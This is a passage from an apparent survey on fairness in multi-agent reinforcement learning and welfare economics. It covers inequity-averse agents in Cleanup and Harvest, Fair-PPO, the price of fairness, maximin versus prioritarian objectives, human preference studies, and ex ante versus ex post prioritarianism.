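Guilt can also lead to levelling down, because an agent can close the gap by earning less. Smoothing makes this more likely than a small β suggests. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) used β = 0.05 and λ = 0.95 for inequity-averse agents in its version of Cleanup. If γ is 0.99, an apple still counts for 0.94 in the smoothed reward one step after the agent eats it and 0.54 after ten steps, for a total of about 17 over time. An agent that stays ahead of everyone therefore loses about 17β per apple. At β = 0.05 the loss is 0.84, which is most of the apple's value. If β is above about 0.06,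 eating the apple is a net loss.

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) gave agents a strong penalty for being ahead in Cleanup, and the agents stopped eating.

### Later tests of the same agents

Hughes and colleagues measured total reward and equality but did not report how the worst-off agent fared. Mohamed and colleagues built the same kind of agent with PPO and did report this. The table gives averages over eight runs, with five agents in Cleanup and seven in a version of Harvest. Benevolent agents receive a bonus that rises with the other agents' average smoothed reward. The last row shows a newer method, explained below.

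| Agents | Cleanup, total | Cleanup, lowest | Harvest, total | Harvest, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5.4 | 211 | 27.9 |
| Inequity-averse | 964 | 95.9 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Benevolent | 1,530 | 0.0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Inequity-averse with look-ahead | 1,353 | 251.5 | 271 | 0.3 |

In Cleanup, inequity aversion clearly helped the worst-off agent. Benevolent agents produced more in total, but a sum of rewards does not show who does the unpaid work. The two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the very poorest got nothing.

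In Harvest, the inequity-averse agents either almost stopped harvesting or fined one another. The average is uncertain because runs varied greatly, but the selfish agents had the highest minimum return in the table. Agents that only rescaled their own reward, using no information about the others, did even better, with a minimum of 31.2.

The benefit in Cleanup also depended on group size. The lowest return among inequity-averse agents was 216 in groups of three, 96 in groups of five and 11 in groups of seven. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that a larger group gives each agent more comparisons to react to, but they did not test this explanation.

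Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, found that inequity aversion had little benefit for total reward with two agents. Inequity-averse pairs earned 0.14 per step in Cleanup and 0.43 in Harvest, while selfish pairs earned 0.12 and 0.49. But the inequity-averse pairs shared the Cleanup rewards more equally. From the reported totals and equality scores, their worse-off agent received roughly 0.04 per step, compared with 0.02 in selfish pairs. This increase came mainly from the free-rider leaving more apples for the other agent, since inequity-averse pairs did no more cleaning than selfish pairs.

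### Agents with unequal rewards

In all these games, every agent gets the same reward for the same apple. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) tested a ten-agent version of Harvest in which an apple was worth 0.5 to half of the agents and 1.5 to the rest. Inequity aversion had worked well when apples were worth the same to everyone. With unequal values, the low-reward agents fell behind whatever they did, and the heavy envy penalties they received made them stop moving altogether. This left them even worse off, because the high-reward agents then collected all the remaining apples.

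To fix this, Demir and colleagues compare each agent with its own past. They rescale its smoothed reward so that the lowest value it has reached counts as 0 and the highest as 1, and they calculate the penalties from these rescaled numbers. They also give some types of agent larger penalties than others, and let agents estimate how distant agents are doing from information passed on by those nearby. With all three changes, both types of agent kept harvesting and fined each other less. (In this version, a "fine" removes the target from the game for 25 steps.)

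The rescaling no longer counts the inherent disadvantage as a gap. Suppose one agent's smoothed reward ranges from 0 to 5 and another's from 0 to 15. When both are at their maximum, both score 1 and neither receives a penalty, although one has three times as much. This is reasonable for judging whether agents are cooperating, but it removes the difference that matters to a designer who wants to help agents that have less because of how the world treats them.

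### Looking ahead and keeping a record

Smoothed rewards include only what an agent has already received. An agent that has just cleaned the river therefore looks badly off, even if apples are about to grow for it, and an agent that has just eaten looks much better off than the others. The look-ahead method in the table above adds an estimate of the reward each agent can expect from its current position. It also doesn't require agents to see each other's rewards, because each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then uses what it has learned to estimate the others' rewards.

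With look-ahead, the worst-off agent's return in Cleanup rose from 95.9 to 251.5, and the five agents shared the cleaning and the apples about equally. But these agents could see the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to a 15 × 15 window, as in the original experiments, agents without memory earned nothing. The reward predictions were still accurate, and adding look-ahead to agents given the true rewards also reduced their harvest to nothing, so the problem was the look-ahead. The agents misestimated the value of positions elsewhere on the map.

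Another weakness is that inequity-averse agents can settle into a pattern where the same ones lose out every time. In the game Escape Room, three of five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 each, so that the other two can leave and receive 10 each. Inequity-averse agents learned to do this and reached the highest possible total, 17, but the same three agents lost 1 in every episode. The smoothed rewards restart with each episode, so the penalties don't depend on who pulled the lever in earlier ones.

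Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a running record of everyone's returns over about 100 episodes and reduced the rewards of agents that had been ahead. The lowest average return rose from −1 to 1.27, while the total fell to 13.1. Most of the lost reward came from poor coordination, because the agents chose independently whether to pull and often too many or too few did.

Wei and colleagues replaced the penalties with a single function of both agents' future returns. In the notation used for the prioritarian family, it is

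(w × R_self^(1−ρ) + (1 − w) × R_other^(1−ρ))^(1/(1−ρ))

where w is the weight on the agent's own return. They set w to 0.3, and ρ to 0.8 in Cleanup and 0.4 in Harvest. For positive returns, the function rises whenever either agent gains, so levelling down never pays. Pairs trained this way earned 0.31 per step in Cleanup and 0.72 in Harvest, about twice as much as the inequity-averse pairs in the first game and two thirds more in the second. By the same rough calculation as before, the worse-off agent in Cleanup received about 0.12 per step, three times as much as with inequity aversion. The weights were chosen separately for each game, however, and the comparison involved only two agents.

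Designers usually set the weight on inequity aversion by trial and error. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, instead estimated one from the happiness ratings of 40 people who made risky choices affecting a partner. Agents trained with this weight chose the safe option about as often as people did. The average gap between the agents' returns fell from 2.55 to 1.55, but their total return also fell, from 22.7 to 18.4. This is weak evidence for the method, because the estimated weight was not statistically distinguishable from zero and each type of agent was trained only once.

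### A designer's penalty on gaps between groups

A designer can also penalise inequality between groups without making any agent compare itself with others. Fair-PPO, which La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, subtracts a multiple of this penalty from the usual PPO objective:

a × |G₁ − G₀| + b × |V₁ − V₀|

G₁ and G₀ are the average returns of a disadvantaged group and everyone else in the last episode, and V₁ and V₀ are the average returns the algorithm predicts for them from now on. The weights a and b control how much the past and predicted gaps count. Because the formula uses absolute values, lowering the better-off group's average reduces the penalty as much as raising the other group's. The penalty doesn't measure inequality within each group.

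La Malfa and colleagues tested Fair-PPO in a berry-growing game where half the agents could move only every second turn. Many settings of a and b narrowed the gap between fast and slow agents but usually reduced total reward. The Fair-PPO policies with the smallest gaps spent more time ripening bushes, which helps other agents, and less time eating. An older method called FEN produced the smallest gap of all, but its agents ate berries until the supply ran out. The two groups were nearly equal because both did badly, with average rewards far lower than under the other methods.

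The second test was a simulated hospital that receives 300 patients a day, some of whom have impaired mobility and need an escort. Three learning agents direct patients to wards, assign escorts and move doctors around. The table compares two versions of Fair-PPO with ordinary PPO, FEN and SOTO, which trains agents partly on a welfare function. The gap is the difference in average reward between patients with and without impairments.

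| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap | Wait for an escort (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-PPO, a = 0.5, b = 0.25 | 68.69 | 5.31 | 4.07 |
| Fair-PPO, a = 0.25, b = 0.5 | 105.84 | 6.62 | 3.94 |
| PPO | 105.92 | 6.83 | 3.94 |
| SOTO | 240.03 | 9.10 | 4.51 |
| FEN | 223.17 | 11.76 | 4.54 |

One version of Fair-PPO reduced the gap in average reward between impaired patients and everyone else by 22 per cent compared with PPO, but it treated 35 per cent fewer patients and made impaired patients wait slightly longer for an escort. The other version reduced the gap by 3 per cent with almost no loss in performance. SOTO had a larger gap than the first version but treated more than three times as many patients. Impaired patients may well have been better off under SOTO, but checking this would require their average reward as well as the gap.

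## What concern for the worst-off costs in total welfare

One version of Fair-PPO narrowed the gap between two groups of patients but treated 35 per cent fewer people than ordinary PPO. The price of fairness puts sacrifices like this on a common scale. It is the share of the best possible total that an objective gives up:

price of fairness = (best total − total under the objective) / best total

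Of the three policies from the first section, A = (1, 20, 20), B = (6, 7, 7) and C = (4, 14, 14), A has the highest total welfare, at 41. Maximin selects B, whose total of 20 is 51 per cent lower than A's. An Atkinson objective with ρ = 1 selects C, whose total of 32 is 22 per cent lower than A's.

### How high the price can go

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, calculated upper limits that depend only on the number of parties, n. They assumed that no utility is negative, that the agent can achieve any mixture of two achievable outcomes (for example, by dividing its time between them), and that every party has the same maximum utility. The price is then at most

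- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for maximin
- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness, which is another name for maximising Nash welfare (ρ = 1)

| Parties | Maximin | Proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 46.8% |
| 100 | 96.1% | 81.0% |

The maximin limit follows from the adversary described earlier. Let each party's maximum be 1 and let m be the best achievable minimum. The adversary can choose weights wⱼ, adding up to 1, for which no policy's weighted total exceeds m. A policy that gives party j its maximum has a weighted total of at least wⱼ, so no weight exceeds m either. Now split any policy's total into two parts:

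Σ uⱼ = Σ (wⱼ/m) uⱼ + Σ (1 − wⱼ/m) uⱼ

The first part is at most 1. The second is at most n − 1/m, because no utility exceeds 1. The best total is therefore at most n + 1 − 1/m. Maximin gives everyone at least m, so its total is at least nm. The ratio of nm to n + 1 − 1/m is lowest at m = 2/(n + 1), where it equals 4n/(n + 1)².

Losses close to these limits can arise in ordinary situations. Suppose an agent tutors ten pupils. Five are studying the same subject, so it can teach them together, but the other five each need private lessons. A pupil's utility is the share of the agent's time spent teaching that pupil. The last column of the table shows the largest loss each objective could cause if a different number of the ten pupils shared the group lesson.

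| Objective | Each pupil in the group | Each other pupil | Total | Price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (ρ = 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 0% | 0% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 4.33 | 13% | 33% |
| ρ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 40% | 47% |
| ρ = 2 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 2.24 | 55% | 56% |
| Maximin | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.67 | 67% | 67% |

Maximin gives the group lesson no more time than a private one, although the group lesson helps five times as many pupils. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) examines how to choose an objective when both efficiency and fairness matter. The table suggests that the choice of ρ largely determines how much total welfare a designer is prepared to risk.

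These limits are worst cases, and measured losses are often far smaller. Rank weights lengthened the average wait at a simulated junction by only 1.5 per cent, and MaxMin-RLHF raised minorities' win rates without lowering the majority's. But losses can also exceed the limits. In the sea otter simulation, maximin reduced the total by 29 per cent with only two parties, most likely because the two species could not reach the same maximum.

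### The hard-to-help party

When the parties' maximum utilities differ, maximin can lose close to 100 per cent of the achievable total welfare, even with only two parties. In the earlier example, an agent's hour can produce ten units for one party or one unit for another. If both start from zero, maximin gives ten elevenths of the hour to the second party, and each ends up with 0.91 units. The total is 1.82 units instead of 10, a loss of 82 per cent. If the hour could produce 100 units for the first party, the loss would be 98 per cent.

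| Objective | Time spent on the hard-to-help party | Easy-to-help party | Hard-to-help party | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.5 | 9% | 9.09 | 0.09 | 8% |
| ρ = 1 | 50% | 5.00 | 0.50 | 45% |
| ρ = 2 | 76% | 2.40 | 0.76 | 68% |
| Maximin | 91% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 82% |

In this problem, when ρ = 1 the agent splits its time equally between the two parties, however hard the second is to help. When ρ is above 1, a party gets more time the harder it is to help, and when ρ is below 1 it gets less.

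A designer can restore the limits by dividing each party's utility by the most that party could get. Maximin would then also split the hour equally. But a party with half a unit out of a possible one would count as no worse off than a party with five units out of ten, so being hard to help would no longer count as a disadvantage.

Maximin also puts no limit on how much others may lose for a tiny gain to the worst-off. Suppose one party has a welfare of 1 and a thousand others have 20, and the agent can raise the first to 1.01 only by lowering all the others to 1.01. Maximin and leximin both favour doing so. If nothing can help the first party, plain maximin gives the agent no reason to help anyone else, because it ranks (1, 2, 2) and (1, 20, 20) equally.

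Leximin fixes the indifference but still allows the unlimited sacrifice. A prioritarian objective with a finite ρ fixes both. When nothing can help the worst-off party, the choice depends on the effects on the others. When something can, the gain justifies only a limited loss to another party. At ρ = 1, raising one party from 1 to 1.01 justifies a loss of up to 0.2 units to a party at 20. This limit rises to 3.3 units at ρ = 2 and 17.8 at ρ = 5. The number of parties affected also matters. At ρ = 2, the same gain does not justify lowering four parties from 20 to 19 each. These limits become very loose when ρ is high or the worst-off party is close to zero.

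### Harsanyi's objection and the Rawlsian replies

Harsanyi criticised maximin using cases where the worst-off person is hard to help. Besides the doctor with one dose of antibiotic, he described a society with money to spend on one of two citizens. One is gifted at mathematics and would gain a great deal from advanced study, while the other has a severe mental disability and would gain only slightly from extra training. Harsanyi thought the money should go to the first, but the difference principle, as he read it, requires giving it to the second however small the benefit. He favoured maximising average utility, which he argued a rational person would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society.

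Rawls replied in 1974 that he meant maximin to apply to a society's basic institutions, not to small-scale decisions. Harsanyi answered that a basic moral principle should not change with the number of people involved. Harsanyi's example of the two citizens involves a decision by society, though Rawls could call it a single spending decision rather than a choice of institutions.

*Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute over which institutions belong to what Rawls called the basic structure. On one account, only legally coercive institutions belong, which leaves out private companies. On another, membership depends on how profoundly an institution affects people. A system that helps courts decide on bail might belong on either account, but a company's tutoring agent could belong only on the second.

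In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls had considered another form of the objection, that it seems extraordinary for a billion-dollar gain to the better-off to be unjust because the worst-off would lose a penny. He replied that such choices do not arise in practice. In a just and competitive economy, higher rewards for the better-off pay for training and encourage effort, which also improves the prospects of the worst-off. This may be a reasonable assumption about economies, but in a learning agent's environment, gains to the better-off need not help the worst-off. If an option gives the worst-off a tiny gain and causes others an enormous loss, a well-trained maximin agent will take it.

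### Priority that depends on how well things are going

A designer might want the priority given to the worst-off to vary with circumstances, as it does in hospitals. Doctors often treat the sickest patients first in normal times, but in a disaster, crisis guidelines give priority for scarce equipment to the patients most likely to survive.

A simple switch between maximising average welfare and maximin can lead to a contradiction. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients. The weaker patient has a 10 per cent chance of survival and the stronger a 50 per cent chance, and the ventilator would double either chance. The hospital maximises average survival in a crisis and uses maximin otherwise. It defines a crisis as welfare below 0.4, measured by whichever rule it is using. If it assumes a crisis, it treats the stronger patient, and average survival is 0.55, which is too high to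 count as a crisis. If it assumes normal times, it treats the weaker patient, and the lowest chance of survival is 0.2, which is low enough to count as a crisis.

Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, avoid this by requiring the level of welfare and the rule used to measure it to agree. In their simplest version, the welfare v of an option satisfies

v = (1 − v) × average + v × minimum

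Utilities here are survival probabilities. The minimum gets more weight as welfare rises. Solving for welfare, v, gives v = average / (1 + average − minimum), so each option has a single score.

Now suppose there are 100 patients with the same survival chances as before, and 50 ventilators.

| Vulnerable patients | Stronger first: expected survivors | Stronger first: v | Vulnerable first: expected survivors | Vulnerable first: v |
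|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71 | 0.441 | 67 | 0.456 |
| 30 | 63 | 0.412 | 51 | 0.389 |

With 10 vulnerable patients, the planner treats them first and accepts 4 fewer survivors. With 30, treating them first would mean 12 fewer survivors, so the planner treats the stronger patients first. The planner switches at the point where vulnerable patients make up 18.75 per cent of the total. With these survival chances, the general threshold is (1 + k)/8, where k is the number of ventilators per patient and lies between 1/7 and 7/9, so having fewer ventilators lowers the threshold. If vulnerable patients outnumber the ventilators, some of them must go without one. The minimum then stays at 0.1, and treating the stronger patients first always scores higher.

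Other situations call for the reverse, giving the worst-off more priority as welfare falls. Echenique and colleagues point out that Indonesia directed school scholarships to its poorest students during the Asian financial crisis of 1997. They also describe objectives that behave this way, including one that follows maximin until everyone reaches a set level and then maximises the sum. Atkinson objectives don't shift in either direction, because doubling or halving everyone's utility leaves their rankings unchanged. A designer who wants an agent to behave differently in a crisis therefore has to decide whether the worst-off should get more priority or less.

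### How much loss people accept

Experiments can show which trade-offs people endorse, but they can't prove those trade-offs right. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked Americans recruited online to choose one drink for two hotel guests. Each of 20 tables showed how much each guest would enjoy four drinks. In one table, the second drink gave the guests 5 and 8 units of enjoyment, and the third gave them 4 and 11. Maximin selects the second drink, while maximising the sum selects the third.

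Gates and colleagues compared four rules: maximising the total, the lowest or the highest utility, and reducing inequality. They estimated how much weight each rule had in explaining each participant's choices. The table shows the percentage of participants whose choices each rule described best.

| Condition | Participants | Minimum | Sum | Highest utility | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant is the manager | 36 | 83 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
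| A robot is the manager | 35 | 63 | 17 | 14 | 6 |
| Robot serving friends | 35 | 83 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Robot serving strangers | 34 | 71 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Participant is a guest but doesn't know which | 33 | 48 | 18 | 27 | 6 |

Maximin described participants' choices best in every condition. It also did so when participants served the same guests two or three drinks and the researchers added up the results, so people seemed to aim for a fair outcome across all the drinks. But the stakes were low. All utilities were positive, and the two guests' combined utility never exceeded 16, so participants never faced a guest who could be helped only through an enormous sacrifice.

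In the last condition, participants chose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position. Rawls expected people in this situation to protect the worst-off, while Harsanyi expected them to maximise the average. When Gates and colleagues fitted one set of weights to everyone in this condition, the minimum got a weight of 0.52 and the sum 0.48. In the other four conditions, the minimum got all the weight. The veil seemed to move people towards Harsanyi's answer, but the differences between conditions were not statistically significant.

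Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, found a shift in the other direction. They recruited 2,508 people for five studies of a tree-harvesting game. Each participant joined a group of four in which some positions offered much better harvests than others. Participants then chose whether the group's AI assistant would follow a principle of helping the most disadvantaged players or one of collecting as many trees as possible, which meant helping those already doing well. Some chose before learning their position and others afterwards.

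| Study | What was different | Odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged, behind the veil compared with knowing one's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | Larger sample | 2.6 times as high |
| 3 | Real-time game | 2.2 times as high |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 times as high |
| 5 | Neutral names for the principles | No significant difference |

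The two results are compatible because the comparison groups differed. Without the veil, participants in the drinks experiment were outsiders with nothing to gain, while those in the harvesting game knew which principle would benefit them. The veil removes the selfish motive in the harvesting game, but in the drinks experiment it makes otherwise impartial participants take a gamble, which is how some of them explained their choices.

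Choices made behind the veil were also more stable. After the game, Weidinger and colleagues gave everyone a new position and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In study 2, some participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged now had a selfish reason to change their minds. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. In study 1, references to fairness in people's explanations accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent.

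In Study 5, the effect disappeared when the principles were called "Principle A" and "Principle B", so some of it may have come from words such as "disadvantaged". The researchers told PsyPost, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), that the results might differ in other uses of AI and other cultures. Participants could only pick one principle or the other, so the odds do not measure how large a loss they would have accepted.

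### Putting a number on the public's priority

In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) measured the rate of exchange directly. They asked a representative sample of 2,068 British adults how valuable it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from different starting points on a 0-to-10 scale. With a rise from 2 to 3 set at 100, the median answer was 80 for a rise from 4 to 5, 60 from 7 to 8 and 49 from 9 to 10. These answers imply a ρ of 0.48.

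With that value, policy A beats the more equal policy C, and the loss in total welfare in the tutoring example is about 12 per cent. But many respondents struggled with the question. The estimate was −0.10 among the 21 per cent who said it made no sense to them at all, and 0.68 and 0.61 in the two groups who understood it best. Since the best policy changes from A to C at about 0.68, even the estimates from those two groups don't show which policy the public would choose.

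The drinks experiment suggests much stronger priority. Anyone who prefers 5 and 8 units to 4 and 11 must have a ρ above about 1.5. Layard and Oparina describe a similar split in studies of income. Estimates usually fall between 0.1 and 0.5 when people judge transfers from richer to poorer, but range from 1 to over 3 when they compare whole societies. In a study by Cooper and colleagues that used gambles over life satisfaction, a rise from 8 to 10 was worth between 2 and 12 per cent of a rise from 2 to 4. In Layard and Oparina's survey, it was worth over 50 per cent. Estimates of ρ therefore depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. A designer also cannot simply copy 0.48 into a reward function, because the meaning of ρ depends on where zero lies.

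### Learning a welfare function from decisions

Another option is to infer the priority from decisions someone has already made. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) assume that a decision-maker ranks options by a weighted power mean, which is the formula Xiong and Singh used with a weight added for each person. With equal weights, it ranks options as an Atkinson objective does. For example, among the three policies, a planner who chooses C over A must have a ρ above 0.68, and one who also chooses C over B must have a ρ below 2.81. More comparisons can narrow the range further.

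Pardeshi and colleagues proved that if the weights are known, the number of comparisons needed for learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, d. If the method must learn the weights as well, the number grows in proportion to d log d. If the decision-maker gets a random tenth of the recorded choices wrong, the method needs about 1.6 times as much data, and if 40 per cent are wrong it needs 25 times as much.

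To test this, Pardeshi and colleagues used data from a US food charity. An earlier project had modelled how much 18 donors, volunteers, staff members and recipients valued each possible destination for a donation. They simulated a decision-maker with a ρ of 2.62, added noise to its choices and tried to recover its welfare function. With enough data, the learned function predicted choices about as well as the true one, even when the choices were very noisy. The estimates of ρ varied more, possibly because changing ρ has little effect on choices when it is already high. In that case, an agent could imitate the decisions well even if nobody could say exactly how much priority the decision-maker gave the worst-off.

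The method assumes that the learner knows how much each option benefits each person, and that the decision-maker was trying to maximise a welfare function of this kind. If officials overlooked a group, the learner may infer that they gave it a low weight, and an agent trained on the result would continue to neglect it.

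## Risk: priority to poor prospects or to poor outcomes

When chance decides who gets what, "worse off" becomes ambiguous, because a person can have good prospects and still end up badly. A prioritarian can therefore apply the concave function f either ex ante or ex post. With E for the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability, the two views are:

- ex ante prioritarianism: maximise Σ f(E[uᵢ])
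- ex post prioritarianism: maximise E[Σ f(uᵢ)]

The order of these steps makes no difference with a plain sum of utilities, but it can with any strictly concave f. Suppose f is the square root. A planner can either toss a fair coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets 100 while the other gets 0, or give each of them 36 for certain.

| Option | Each person's expectation | Ex ante score | Ex post score |
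|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 50 | √50 + √50 = 14.1 | √100 + √0 = 10 |
| 36 each | 36 | √36 + √36 = 12 | √36 + √36 = 12 |

The ex ante view favours the coin, while the ex post view favours 36 each even though both people expect more from the coin. In *Inequality and Uncertainty*, Adler and Sanchirico (2006) describe the choice as one between "equality of prospects" and "prospects for equality". They also warn that the name "ex post" can mislead. Both views tell the planner what to do before the coin lands.

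### Diamond's fair lottery

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's utilitarianism with a well-known argument for caring about prospects. Suppose only one of two people, Ann and Bob, can receive a benefit, and their claims to it are equally strong. Giving it to Ann produces the same total as tossing a coin for it, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Diamond thought tossing the coin was better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

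Under ex ante prioritarianism, giving Ann 100 outright scores 10 and the coin scores 14.1, which matches Diamond's view. On the ex post view both options score 10, because either way one person ends up with 100 and the other with nothing.

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) gives two explanations of why a lottery might be fairer. One is that it prevents favouritism, in which case it adds nothing when everyone knows that the planner is impartial. The other is that a chance is itself something to share equally. If so, a full description of the outcome should include the chances people had, and an outcome in which Bob has nothing but had an even chance of 100 is less unfair than one in which he has nothing and never had a chance.

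A planner who judges these fuller outcomes can prefer tossing the coin to giving Ann the benefit without adopting the ex ante view, so Diamond's case doesn't settle the dispute. But the planner can no longer use the ex post formula as it stands, because it counts only utilities.

### The ex ante Pareto principle

According to the ex ante Pareto principle, if everyone has a higher expected utility under one option than under another, the first option is better. Ex ante prioritarianism satisfies this principle because f is increasing, so raising everyone's expected utility raises every term in the sum.

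Ex post prioritarianism breaks the principle even when only one person is involved. If Ann alone faces the choice, the certain 36 scores 6 and the coin scores ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5, so the planner chooses the 36 even though the coin gives Ann an expected 50. The curve in f is meant to favour worse-off people, but it also favours the worse of one person's possible outcomes, which makes the planner averse to risk on Ann's behalf.

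In *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, Gustafsson (2021) shows that this happens with every strictly concave f. A gamble with equal chances of 1 − δ and 1 + δ + ε has a higher expected utility, 1 + ε/2, than a certain utility of 1. But if ε is small enough, the possible loss lowers f by more than the possible gain raises it, so the gamble is worse on the ex post view.

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem shows that the problem extends beyond one formula. Anyone who accepts the ex ante Pareto principle and ranks options by the expected value of some social score must give each person's utility a fixed weight. Fixed weights do not increase when people are worse off, so a prioritarian has to reject one of the two assumptions.

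The principle may, however, rest on a mistake about what is good for people. It assumes that a prospect is better for someone whenever it gives them a higher expectation of well-being, which *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* calls the Bernoulli axiom. If a guaranteed 36 is better for Ann than the coin flip, a planner who chooses it does not act against her interests. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve rule out this reply by defining utility so that one prospect has a higher expectation than another exactly when an ideally rational guardian would prefer it for the person's sake.

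Another worry is that the principle is incomplete, because expectations can depend on how one picks people out. Ann and Bob each expect 50 from the coin, but "the person who will lose the toss" expects nothing. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* distinguishes two ways of completing the principle. On the more demanding reading, an option has to be better for everyone however one describes them, and the coin fails that test. The less demanding reading turns the principle into a version of utilitarianism. Even the demanding reading conflicts with the ex post view when Ann is the only person involved, since no description of her makes her certain to lose.

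### One person's risk and two people's conflict

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2009 that trade-offs within one life differ morally from trade-offs between lives, and that the Priority View does not account for this difference. *Priority or Equality for Possible People?* (Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey, 2016) illustrates this with two people, Chelsey and Dave. The table uses one set of numbers that fits the paper's example, and f is again the square root.

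| Option | Heads: Chelsey, Dave | Tails: Chelsey, Dave | Ex ante score | Ex post score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60, 60 | 60, 60 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| Chelsey's gamble | 40, 60 | 81, 60 | 15.52 | 15.41 |
| Gamble at Chelsey's expense | 40, 60 | 60, 81 | 15.47 | 15.41 |

In the second row, Chelsey bears the risk and would also get the gain. If the gamble goes badly, the planner can still tell her that it was the best choice for her on the information available. In the third row, she bears the risk while Dave gets the chance of a gain, so the planner cannot give her that justification, and she ends up worse off than him whatever happens.

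The ex post view gives the two gambles the same score, because each produces either 40 and 60 or 60 and 81. The score doesn't depend on whether one person or two people occupy the better and worse positions. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey argue that this neglects both the unity of one person's life and the separateness of different people's lives. On the ex ante view, Chelsey's gamble is acceptable, but the one that disadvantages her is not.

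Parfit answered Otsuka and Voorhoeve in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, which discusses how one-person cases differ from many-person cases and the relative importance of actual and expectable benefits. One prioritarian response is to deny that the one-person case is special. If a benefit matters more when a person's level is lower, then raising Chelsey from 40 to 60 matters more than raising her from 60 to 80, whether or not Dave exists. Another is to restrict priority to conflicts between people. *Restricted Prioritarianism or Competing Claims?* (Lange 2016) compares this restricted view with a close rival. Both require a distribution to be justifiable to each person according to the strength of that person's claim, but they disagree about what makes a claim strong. A restricted view avoids the objection but is less simple than the original, on which only a person's own level matters.

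Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey also object that the ex ante view ranks two options equally when both give everyone the same expectation and the same total, even if one leaves whoever ends up worst off with more. They think the planner should choose the option with the better worst outcome, and conclude that both expected and final well-being matter. Suppose each counts for half. In the coin case, the winner counts as having 75 and the loser 25, so the coin scores 13.7, still more than 36 each. But if the prize were only 74, the coin would score 11.8, less than the certain option, even though each person would expect 37 from it. Mixing the two considerations therefore makes violations of ex ante Pareto rarer but does not eliminate them.

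### Deciding as if fully informed

In an earlier article, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue against the ex ante Pareto principle itself. Two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them both the same medicine, chosen from two. The first leaves each child with a considerable visual impairment (a utility of 0.8). The second leaves one child with excellent vision (1) and the other with a severe impairment (0.65). Each child is equally likely to be the one with excellent vision, so each has an expected utility of 0.825 from the second medicine.

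Suppose Teresa would choose the first medicine if she knew which child would do badly under the second. (The square root isn't concave enough to produce this choice. In the Atkinson family, ρ has to be above about 1.3.) She doesn't know which child it would be, but she knows she would make the same choice either way. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve call it a requirement of rationality that someone who knows they would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state of the world should rank them that way before learning which state is actual.

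Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reject Teresa's possible defence that the second medicine gave each child the better prospect, because it relies on the judgment of guardians who lack information. If Teresa knew that Bill would get the severe impairment, she could hardly defend the choice to him by pointing out that his guardian hadn't known. Fully informed guardians would disagree, and whichever child stood to lose would have the stronger claim.

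The argument is narrower than the ex post formula because it applies only to gambles that are certain to leave somebody badly off. When only Adam's sight is at stake, a fully informed Teresa would choose the risky medicine in one state and the safe one in the other, so the principle doesn't determine her choice. She can then maximise his expected utility, as Otsuka and Voorhoeve recommend.

Some real decisions resemble this. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because it judged that, for each woman, the expected harms of screening, such as those from follow-up tests, modestly outweighed the expected benefits. But screening would have helped women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off.

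Because doctors act partly as their patients' agents, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve don't conclude that doctors should have told women to accept a test that was against their expected interests. But public officials are also responsible for how health is distributed. They could move money from other services into making screening less burdensome, for example by reducing false alarms. In Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's view, this might be right even if it slightly lowered every woman's expected benefit from the health system as a whole.

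An ex ante prioritarian can reject the full-information principle, but doing so has an awkward consequence. In the coin case, the planner prefers the coin before the toss, even though learning how it would land, whether heads or tails, would make the planner prefer 36 each.

### Choosing after the coin lands

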